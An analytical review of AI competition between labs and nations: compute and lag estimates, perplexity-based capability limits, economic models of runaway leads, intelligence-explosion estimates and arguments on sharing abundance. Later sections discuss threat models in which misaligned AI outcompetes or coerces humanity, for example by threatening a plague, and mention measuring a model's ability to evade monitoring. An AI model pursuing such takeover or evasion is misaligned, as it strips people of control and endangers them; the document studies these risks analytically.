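Gaps in money and computing power are far larger than any of these. The AI Index counted $109.1 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024, nearly 12 times China's $9.3 billion, though this leaves out Chinese state funding. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate that one leading American developer has computing power equal to 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's.

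A follower with the leader's methods but only a thirty-sixth of its compute could match the leader's present model once better software had cut the compute needed 36-fold. If the follower's compute didn't grow, this would take about 19 months at Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold cut each year. It would take 11 months at the fast end of Epoch's range (50-fold a year) and about five years at the slow end (twofold). Most measured lags are shorter than all three of these estimates.

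The 36-fold figure covers everything a company does with its chips, including serving customers and running experiments. The gap in compute for training a single model may be much smaller. A follower's budget also grows, so it doesn't have to rely on software improvements alone.

Another reason could be that some followers are more efficient. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts partly credit efficiency for China's progress. However, a model trained efficiently can still be expensive to use. By December, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index at an average cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01.

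Mertens and colleagues found company-specific efficiency gains as large as 61-fold, more than enough to offset a 36-fold disadvantage. But the largest gains were mostly in small models, so secret efficiency is a weak explanation for how a follower keeps pace at the frontier.

Such secrets also make it harder to estimate how fast software improves. One of Epoch AI's estimates assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false, and that correcting it could make the estimated rate of improvement up to nine times slower, as Epoch AI acknowledges. If software improves that slowly, a follower with little compute would need many years to catch up by itself, so short lags would be strong evidence that followers are learning from leaders.

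### Progress that comes from the leader

In 2026 American federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American models. This practice, called distillation, lets a follower get some of the results of a leader's spending without spending as much. Followers can also steal a leader's methods, hire its former staff or smuggle in chips.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a government thinking of slowing its own companies down should ask how the gap would change if it did, which can't be read from today's lag. They therefore divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own compute, talent and data. The part derived from the United States comes from distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, training materials bought from American suppliers,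 and the use of American models for research.

A hypothetical follower is 12 points behind the leader and gains 24 points a year, half of them by copying the leader. If the leader pauses but keeps selling access to its models, the follower catches up in six months. If the leader also prevents all copying, the follower needs a year. Once it catches up, it has nothing left to copy and can advance only through its own work, at 12 points a year. So two followers with the same lag could pose very different threats to a leader that pauses, depending on how much of their progress comes from copying.

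tilmanr and Schaeffer pay most attention to distillation because it may account for a lot of China's progress and seems relatively easy to fix. If they are right, some of the widening in late 2026 may come from the crackdown that Ahmed describes. Greater compute could explain the same widening, and the scores cannot separate the two causes.

### Perplexity as a limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that developers compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Developers could then adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, and promise not to cross each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their AI.

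The loss discussed in the previous section is the logarithm of perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely next tokens. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that, on a fixed set of OpenAI's private code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (about 2.5). A model with a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1) began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

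In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI would take less than five months to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the newer rate, compared with nearly three years at the older one.

The faster rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum commenter suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but says the curve could also be distorted because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4.

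On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Their reason was that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

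Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss curve and explained why he wouldn't rely on it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects first that loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. His figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates, compare OpenAI models' loss with their scores on an index that Anthropic uses internally:

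| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. OpenAI's own curve has the same problem. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 despite almost three years of progress, nearly all of it in later training.

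Kaplan's second objection is that a company could adjust how it trains or tests a model to worsen the model's measured loss without making it weaker. His third is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) adds that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed tasks in this kind of training to some recent incidents. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which limit the industry adopts, but the numbers for GPT-4.5 and o3 support the first objection.

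The biggest problem in measuring leads is that each company tests its models on its own private code. A loss of 0.76 at OpenAI and 0.76 at Anthropic would not mean the same thing. Outsiders can compare how steeply the two companies' loss curves fall, but they can't tell which company is ahead. A shared test set would help, although companies would have to keep it out of their training data.

Perplexity does have an advantage over a compute limit, which would miss efficiency gains that a company keeps secret. Those gains would lower the loss if they improved pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges, however, that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

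Kaplan would track loss alongside a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. A capability index also has weaknesses, since developers can train for its tests and it may miss real progress in pretraining. OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026 while the ECI did not, and METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

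Both measures describe how capable a single model is, as does a limit set relative to human ability, but they leave out how many copies of it a company can run. If every developer stopped at the same limit, their models would become about equally capable, but a company with 36 times as many chips as another could still run 36 times as many copies.

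## When an early lead feeds on itself

A company that can run 36 times as many copies of a model as its rival can sell more of their work and spend the income on more chips. If the rival earns less and buys fewer, the gap may keep growing even though neither company has a secret the other lacks. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models this process between two economic blocs. It uses the term *decisive economic advantage* for a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

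The definition depends on whether the gap is growing, so even a small lead can qualify. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, such a lead doesn't imply that the leader could force anyone to obey.

### Three gaps that drive each other

Sytsma assumes that AI can do any work a person can, and tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower:

- *X* is the gap in technology, meaning how good each side's AI is.
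- *Z* is the gap in deployment, meaning how much work each side's economy gives to AI.
- *H* is the gap in hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI.

Each gap is the difference between the logarithms of the two sides' levels, so it measures their ratio. A gap of 0 means the sides are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. If both levels double, the gap stays the same. The model therefore describes only relative power, and a follower could be getting richer very quickly while falling further behind.

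Once any initial head start has ended, the gaps change as follows:

d*X*/d*t* = *λx* · *X* + *β* · min(*Z*, *H*)

d*Z*/d*t* = *ρ* · *X* + *λz* · *Z* − *τ* · max(*Z* − *H*, 0)

d*H*/d*t* = *μ* · *Y* + *λh* · *H*

Here *λx*, *λz* and *λh* are single numbers that set how each gap affects itself. A negative value means the gap shrinks as the follower catches up. At −0.14, for example, it halves in about five years. In Sytsma's simulations *λz* and *λh* are always negative, but *λx* can be positive. In that case the leader's better AI helps it build better AI still, and Sytsma says an intelligence explosion is present.

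The other numbers connect the gaps. *β* measures learning by doing, in which a bloc that uses AI more gets more data and experience for improving it. Only AI that is running provides these, so the first equation uses the smaller of *Z* and *H*. *ρ* measures how far better technology leads to wider use, and *τ* measures how strongly a hardware shortage limits that use. *Y* is the gap in income per person, and *μ* is the effect of extra income on hardware. If investment responds quickly, *Y* equals *X* + *Z* when hardware is plentiful and *X* + *H* when it is scarce.

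### When the gap grows

Suppose hardware is plentiful and the technology gap stays at *X* for a while. The deployment gap settles where the push from better technology, *ρX*, balances its own decay, which happens at *Z* = *ρX*/(−*λz*). That deployment gap then adds *βρX*/(−*λz*) a year to the technology gap, while the follower's catching up removes −*λx* · *X*. The first amount is larger if

*βρ* > *λx* · *λz*

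The left side is the strength of the loop between using AI and improving it, and the right side is the strength of catch-up. If *λx* is positive, the technology gap grows even without any contribution from deployment.

When this test's condition holds, any initial lead will grow, however small. If the follower got slightly ahead before hardware became scarce, the same feedback would widen its lead instead.

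When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through income instead. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI and learns more from it. If *λx* is negative, the gap then grows if

*βμ* > *λx* · (*λh* + *μ*)

Sytsma illustrates the model with several invented cases, three of which do not involve an intelligence explosion:

| Case | Hardware plentiful | Gap | Hardware scarce | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
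| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625 | Shrinks | 0.0005 against 0.06 | Shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | Grows | 0.01 against 0.015 | Shrinks |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | Grows | 0.09 against 0.02 | Grows |

In the "scaling wall" case, each gap decays quickly (all three *λ*s are −0.25) and the feedbacks between them are weak. The technology and deployment gaps eventually halve about every four years.

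The catch-up effect is almost as strong in the "development flywheel" case, where the *λ*s are −0.2, but *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9. While hardware is plentiful, the logarithmic gap doubles about once a year. Doubling a logarithm squares the ratio, so a twofold lead would become fourfold after one year, 16-fold after two and 256-fold after three. But deployment soon outgrows the hardware, and the logarithmic gap then doubles only about every four and a half years.

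Scarce hardware reverses the outcome only in the "stable gap" case. Even there, the gap would take about 30 years to halve, so a government planning for the next decade might as well treat it as permanent.

### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted between three months and two years, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. In about 80% of the runs, the conditions favoured a growing gap.

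Sytsma also counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that point, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income each year. The share of runs that reached this gap ranged from 39%, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62%, with a two-year head start and fast investment. A longer head start hardly changed how many runs diverged. It mainly helped more of the diverging runs reach the hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

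Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached that gap by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two through the development flywheel alone. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years for runs with an intelligence explosion, some of which took only three, and 14.5 years for runs without one.

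In the diverging runs that fell short of a hundredfold gap, the leader's income ended at only about 1.3 times the follower's on average. These runs count as decisive economic advantages because the conditions still favoured a growing gap, but few people would call a 30% lead after 20 years decisive.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

The 80% figure depends heavily on the range of values Sytsma sampled. He drew *λx* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws should be positive, and every positive draw diverges by construction. Roughly 44% of the other draws must also have diverged. If the range had ended at 0.10, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive, and about 58% of runs would have diverged, assuming the negative draws behaved as before.

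The ranges for *β* and *ρ* also favour divergence when hardware is plentiful. Both run from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, while the catch-up term *λx* · *λz* can't exceed 0.108. Sytsma says these two ranges have no empirical precedent. He chose them to explore what could happen and doesn't present the results as forecasts.

The upper limit of *λx* comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma started from an estimate that software progress doubles AI's effective compute every six months, which is a rise of about 1.4 a year in its natural logarithm. He supposed that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up to itself:

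0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

This seems to be the wrong kind of number for *λx*. The calculation gives how much the technology gap rises each year, but in the model *λx* multiplies the existing gap. Suppose the leader's technology starts 28% better than its rival's, a gap of 0.25. If the gap rises by 0.5 every year, the leader's technology is about 190 times as good as its rival's after ten years. If *λx* is 0.5 instead, the leader's technology is over ten quadrillion times as good by then, even without any other feedback. The highest values of *λx* therefore can't describe a real economy for long.

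Catch-up may also get stronger as the gap widens, since a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that the gap would then become very large but finite, rather than growing forever. Its final size depends on how strong this effect is. If the technology gap *X* changes by 0.2*X* − 0.04*X*² a year, it stops growing at 5, where the leader's technology is about 150 times as good as the follower's. With 0.1 in place of 0.04, it stops at 2, where the leader's technology is only about seven times as good. Nobody has measured this coefficient for AI.

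### Evidence for an intelligence explosion

Since nearly all the hundredfold gaps required a positive *λx*, the likelihood of an intelligence explosion matters more than the rest of the model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. He finds that it could only if both the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of research it does per unit of compute grow fast enough. Otherwise, either the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, or progress is limited by the tasks that still need people.

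Tadepalli measures each by its *returns*, the number of times it doubles when the total research done doubles. Both returns must exceed 1, because ideas get harder to find. From recent data he estimates returns of 3.45 for the share of tasks (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, rising from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. His ranges are better grounded in data than Sytsma's range for *λx*, but he leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would stop the process.

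AI already does a good deal of AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

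Estimates of how far an explosion would go are very uncertain. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A forum version of the paper describes the underlying model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

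These estimates describe how fast AI improves. They don't measure *λx*, which describes whether being ahead makes a developer improve faster than its rival. Suppose a leader with a six-month lead makes three years of progress in one year while the follower continues at the old pace. The lead grows to two and a half years of progress at that pace. But if the follower's AI speeds up its research just as much, the ratio between them may not change.

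### What a follower could do

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. One strategy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of infrastructure. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. He applied both to the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and counted how many no longer did so by year 20:

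| Strategy | Strength | Prevented, with an intelligence explosion | Prevented, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial does little against an intelligence explosion partly because Sytsma gave it only a small effect on *λx*. The medium version lowers *λx* by 0.04 and the strong version by 0.06. Strong denial would therefore reduce a *λx* of 0.30 only to 0.24, and the technology gap would keep feeding itself. The kind of sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues describe would aim for a much larger reduction, but Sytsma's figures don't show whether it would work.

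Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this best for intelligence explosions, where strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time if it began early. Without an explosion, force seems at least as important as timing. At the fivefold gap, strong denial succeeded three times as often as weak denial, and it worked about equally well over a range of early starting points.

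A real follower might not be able to carry out either strategy. The United States can restrict China's access to advanced chips because it and its allies control much of the supply. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income would have to withhold things that the leader may make for itself.

The model also leaves out military power, trade in goods and the possibility that people lose control of their AI. Income is only one source of power, and a much poorer state with secure nuclear weapons could still deter an invasion. Leaving out alliances may matter even more for the economic result, since rivals could combine against the leader.

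### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, compares the leader with the whole world. Davidson argues that a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Today a larger economy doesn't necessarily grow faster than a smaller one. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country could turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger.

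He illustrates this with the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

in which *Y*₀ is a country's initial output and the growth rate at any moment is *k* times its current output. Suppose A starts with an output of 2 and grows at 4% a year, while B starts with 1 and grows at 2%. After 20 years A's output is 10 and B's is about 1.7, so A is six times as large. After 24 years it is 26 times as large. The formula makes A's output infinite in year 25, so real growth would have to depart from it before then.

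The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely with each other, they would together be the larger economy and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of pulling away. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. He also thinks an AI lead could raise the United States' own share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

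Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips by itself. Davidson imagines that output might fall to a third of its previous level everywhere. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy could double in a year or less, it would recover quickly.

Members of such a bloc might also hesitate because they could be left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this risk would stop a bloc that shares an ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent a split.

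A country that pulled ahead might make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Without new resources, it would eventually approach the limits of technology, and others would catch up.

Davidson considers it possible but unlikely that a single company could outgrow the world. In his example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI owns $1 trillion of factories and robots and has nine months to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. It would succeed if its capital doubled every month, reaching $512 trillion. He originally expected capital to double in about a year, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion, but he later found much faster doubling more plausible.

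### How fast technology spreads

Davidson regards the spread of technology as the strongest objection to his argument. Countries behind the frontier can copy what others had to discover, and Japan and China grew much faster than the United States in the 20th century by doing so. AI developers have copied each other too. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length, a published graph of its performance made similar systems much easier to build.

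A leader could try to keep its technology at home, but it would be giving up absolute gains for relative ones. If the United States did this, American companies would lose sales and the country would be poorer than if it had traded freely, although its share of future world output would be larger. Companies competing for customers would resist, so Davidson thinks the policy would take a large, well-coordinated effort, perhaps by an alliance against authoritarian countries or by a small group that had seized power.

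He also expects AI to spread production abroad by default. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, and American AI would earn the most by working with them. For example, an American system might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there.

Spying may become harder if AI systems replace human researchers. A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that nobody would be left to leak secrets or for a foreign government to recruit. The commenter concludes that even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. Replacing researchers would reduce leaks from inside a company, but rivals could still learn from the products it sold.

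Historical evidence mostly supports diffusion. Besides Britain's failure to keep its industrial technology at home, Sytsma's article cites the erosion of American dominance in semiconductors. Neither example tests Kokotajlo's assumption that a single AI project would leak less than a whole economy.

Some leads have lasted much longer. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives the example of aircraft engines, where Chinese companies still trailed the top producers despite government support, because research is expensive and experience matters a lot. Medical research, by contrast, spreads easily to rivals, so a government that cares mainly about its relative position has less reason to fund it. Ding and Dafoe note that medical research still brings absolute benefits.

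AI has something in common with both. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy, and trailing developers' best models have usually been only months behind the leaders'. But Sytsma argues that catching up in capability doesn't close the gaps in deployment and infrastructure. A follower that stole the leader's model today would still need years to build as many data centres and power stations.

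## Whether a smaller share matters when everyone has more

A country that never catches up with an AI leader may still become far richer than any country is today. If it does, its people might not care much that the leader has pulled further ahead. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, bases a case for cooperation on this possibility in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018). He asks how rivals would behave if they expected AI to multiply the world's resources a thousandfold.

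His later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), measures the value of resources on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Suppose A and B each start with half a unit of resources, and A can either split the enlarged total equally or try to take 90% of it:

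| Growth in the total | Equal split | A takes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | A 0.75, B 0.75 | A 1.35, B 0.15 |
| Thousandfold | A 500, B 500 | A 900, B 100 |

If A and B start with equal shares and A ends up with 90% of the total, B's outcome depends on how much the total grows. With 50% growth, B loses 70% of what it started with, but with thousandfold growth, it ends up with 200 times what it started with.

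A also gains less from greed when the total grows more. On the logarithmic scale, taking 90% is worth about 2.4 times as much to A as an equal split if the total grows by 50%, but only 9% more if it grows a thousandfold. Drexler adds that trying to take most of the resources is likely to start a conflict. If a failed attempt would return A to its original half unit, A should try to take 90% after 50% growth only if the chance of failure is below 59%, and after thousandfold growth only if it is below 8%.

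The result comes from how much A has to lose. Moving from half of the total to 90% multiplies A's resources by 1.8 however large the total is, so on a logarithmic scale the gain is always worth the same. Drexler notes that most people would want to double their present income much more than they would want to double an enormous windfall, so real preferences may support his argument better than the logarithmic formula does.

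Drexler also assumes that decision-makers treat the whole expansion as a single choice. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If A and B bargained over each doubling separately, A would accept a risk of up to 46% in the first round to get a 90% share, and they might be at war before reaching the later rounds. The argument works best if governments believe in the coming abundance before it arrives, which is why Drexler wants them to discuss it early.

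### Values that modest resources can satisfy

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) makes a related argument about generosity. Some values are "resource-satiable", meaning that limited resources can satisfy them almost completely. If the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, about six doublings, 5% of its output would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. If one state became so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everybody else an excellent life, giving 0.1% instead of nothing would matter far more than giving 10% instead of 1%.

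Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people's desire for power is limited too. Most would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This seems right, but politics and business may select leaders who want power more than most people do.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply the same reasoning to a future shared with conscious machines. They think that giving the machines 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01% might be at least 90% as good for humans as giving humans everything, because the total would be so large. On this view, an extremely unequal division can still give both sides nearly all they want.

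Under some values, more resources are always better. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, for as long as possible, can use every additional galaxy. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* objects to leaving humanity a tiny share of the resources in space, because a small stock of energy limits how long people and civilizations can last.

### A hundred times richer and easier to defeat

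Now suppose that A's share falls from 50% to 5% while total resources grow from 100 units to 100,000. A's resources rise from 50 to 5,000, so it can buy a hundred times as much of anything whose price has stayed the same. B's rise from 50 to 95,000. If the two fight and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined resources, as in the ratio contest with an exponent of 1, A's chance falls from 50% to 5%. With an exponent of 3, it would fall to about 1 in 7,000.

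Whether A is better off depends on how likely the fight is. If defeat would leave A with 0.5 units, a hundredth of what it had at the start, the loss is as large on the logarithmic scale as the hundredfold gain, so A should prefer the richer world as long as its chance of that defeat is below one half. If A's people expect defeat to kill them, they will want much better odds.

In *The Prestige Dilemma of States* (2009), Robert Kelly accepts that economic growth can benefit everyone but argues that one state's gain in security or prestige is always another's loss. This is too strong for security, since two states may both be safe if each can retaliate after a nuclear attack.

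A's 5% chance also assumes that both sides put the same fraction of their resources into the contest. If B spent only 2% of its resources on weapons, A could match it by spending 38% of its own. A would still have 3,100 units left, 62 times its original wealth. But B could spend more than A's entire wealth on weapons by using less than 6% of its resources, so A's safety would depend on B keeping its weapons spending low.

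Drexler answers that A doesn't need to match B if A's defence is good enough. He thinks advanced technology could produce systems that protect their owner without threatening anyone else, so a state could be secure despite having far fewer resources. This holds in Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model once the defender has full coverage, but not in their missile example. Most of the case for abundance depends on stable defence being possible, which the 2024 article asserts but leaves to later work to argue.

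### Goods that growth does not multiply

Economists call a good *positional* if its value depends on how much of it other people have. Status is the usual example. Only one state can be the most powerful, however rich all of them become. Shulman and Bostrom describe the pleasure people take in relative status, or in power over others, as "structurally scarce".

Drexler suggests that growth could leave everyone's rank where it is. Billionaires would build starships, while the world's poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy people who mainly fear losing their place, but it offers nothing to those who want to rise. Bostrom and colleagues think a transition to superintelligence could also reshuffle ranks drastically. If so, many of today's leaders would have reason to resist the transition to protect their rank. Drexler concedes that the desire for power over others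 remains a problem.

Goods in fixed supply cause a similar difficulty even for people who don't care about status. Suppose A and B spend the same fraction of their wealth on land, and the amount of land never changes. When A's share of the wealth falls from half to 5%, the share of the land it can buy also falls from half to 5%, even though A has a hundred times as much of everything else. If A needs land to grow food, its gain in other goods may not make up for the lost land.

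### Promises to the weaker side

B might promise to leave A its 5%, but Shulman and Bostrom consider stopping one side from trampling the other later the harder part of their own proposal. Describing a future in which both sides do well is easy by comparison. Powell thought that fear of a broken promise could lead to preventive war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, argue that even a weaker but rising state may prefer war, and that the risk grows when institutions constrain the stronger state less.

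However, B would give up very little by keeping the promise. Seizing A's share would increase B's resources from 95,000 units to 100,000, a gain of about 5%. If a failed attack would return B to its original 50 units, then on the logarithmic scale B should attack only if the chance of failure is below 0.7%. Even if B valued every unit equally, it should attack only if that chance is below 5%. A therefore needs only a small but credible chance of ruining B to be safe. If B had weapons that removed that chance, this calculation would no longer give B a reason not to attack.

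Institutions could provide some of the protection instead. Drexler expects AI to enable agreements that nobody could carry out without it. The AI inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest might be one example. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that are motivated to uphold the rules, including when they design their successors. This moves the problem to an earlier stage, because someone has to build those minds correctly while the weaker side still has a say.

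The best time to agree to share the gains from superintelligence is probably before anyone knows who will lead. Bostrom and colleagues compare such an agreement to insurance. Actors who are unsure whether they will win, and who would gain little from wealth beyond a certain point, should all want a scheme that pays the losers. Once an actor knows it has won, it has no selfish reason to join. By late 2026 a few companies and two countries were well ahead of everyone else, so these leaders had less reason to want such insurance than they would have had ten years earlier.

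### Whether humanity could keep its share

The weaker side could also be humanity as a whole, with AI systems as the stronger one. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano explores a reason to hope that people could keep their share of influence. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with unintended goals controls 1%. People could divide their resources into 99 equal parts and use their own AI systems to manage each part as effectively as the other AI manages its 1%. No part should then fall behind, so people should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future.

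The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unwanted AI could use, a group of people with similar resources could use a similar one. This would give them "flexible influence", which they could later use for whatever they decided they wanted. The name comes from game theory, where mathematicians can prove that the second player in some games has no winning strategy, because the first player could copy it.

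Christiano treats this as an assumption and lists ways it could fail. Most obviously, people may not learn to build AI systems that do what they want, or such systems may be less effective than ones built without that restriction. People are also physically vulnerable. An AI could threaten to release a plague that would kill them and leave computers unharmed, although computers depend on fragile infrastructure of their own. A rival could also redirect an AI that serves a person's wishes by manipulating what that person wants.

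People may also care less about the distant future than an AI does. Suppose everyone's investments earn 30% a year. The AI reinvests everything, while people spend a third of their earnings, so their resources grow by 20% a year. An AI that starts with 1% of the total catches up with humanity after about 57 years. By then people have more than 30,000 times their original resources, which is a huge gain in absolute terms, even though their share has fallen from 99% to 50%.

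Christiano thinks this kind of impatience might give the AI only a one-time advantage. If people who reinvest everything own a tenth of human resources, they start with 9.9 times as much as the AI and keep that ratio forever. The long-term future would belong mostly to them. That is better than losing it to the AI, but the owners of the other 90% of human wealth would have hardly any influence. A handful of people could also own the 99% in the original argument, so keeping humanity's share would not guarantee most individuals anything.

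Christiano also worries that, even without being outcompeted, people might hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because doing so seemed wise at the time.

### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence in this way without any AI trying to take it. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because they depend on people. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does these jobs better, companies and states that keep using people will lose to competitors that don't, and the need to keep people satisfied will weaken.

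Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that match the two standards of power. In *relative disempowerment*, people keep or increase their wealth but control a shrinking part of the economy. They compare this to the Indigenous cultures of North America, some of which now produce more elaborate art and reach more people than ever, while remaining marginal in the countries around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

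The first outcome could lead to the second. A population that is a hundred times richer but has little influence can't easily object if the economy later stops producing what it needs. It also seems possible that people with a small share would remain comfortable for centuries because supplying them takes so few resources. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to fear the worse outcome but don't estimate how likely it is.

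Redistribution is the obvious remedy, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys policies for an economy in which AI does all essential work and wages make up a rapidly shrinking share of people's income. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that such policies make people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. They compare this to the situation in "rentier states", which are funded by oil revenue and so have less need to listen to taxpayers.

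*Position* (2026) concludes that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It overstates its evidence by claiming that most people in states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many citizens there are well off but have little say in how they are governed, which makes these countries better examples of relative disempowerment. Norway supports the paper's point about timing, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

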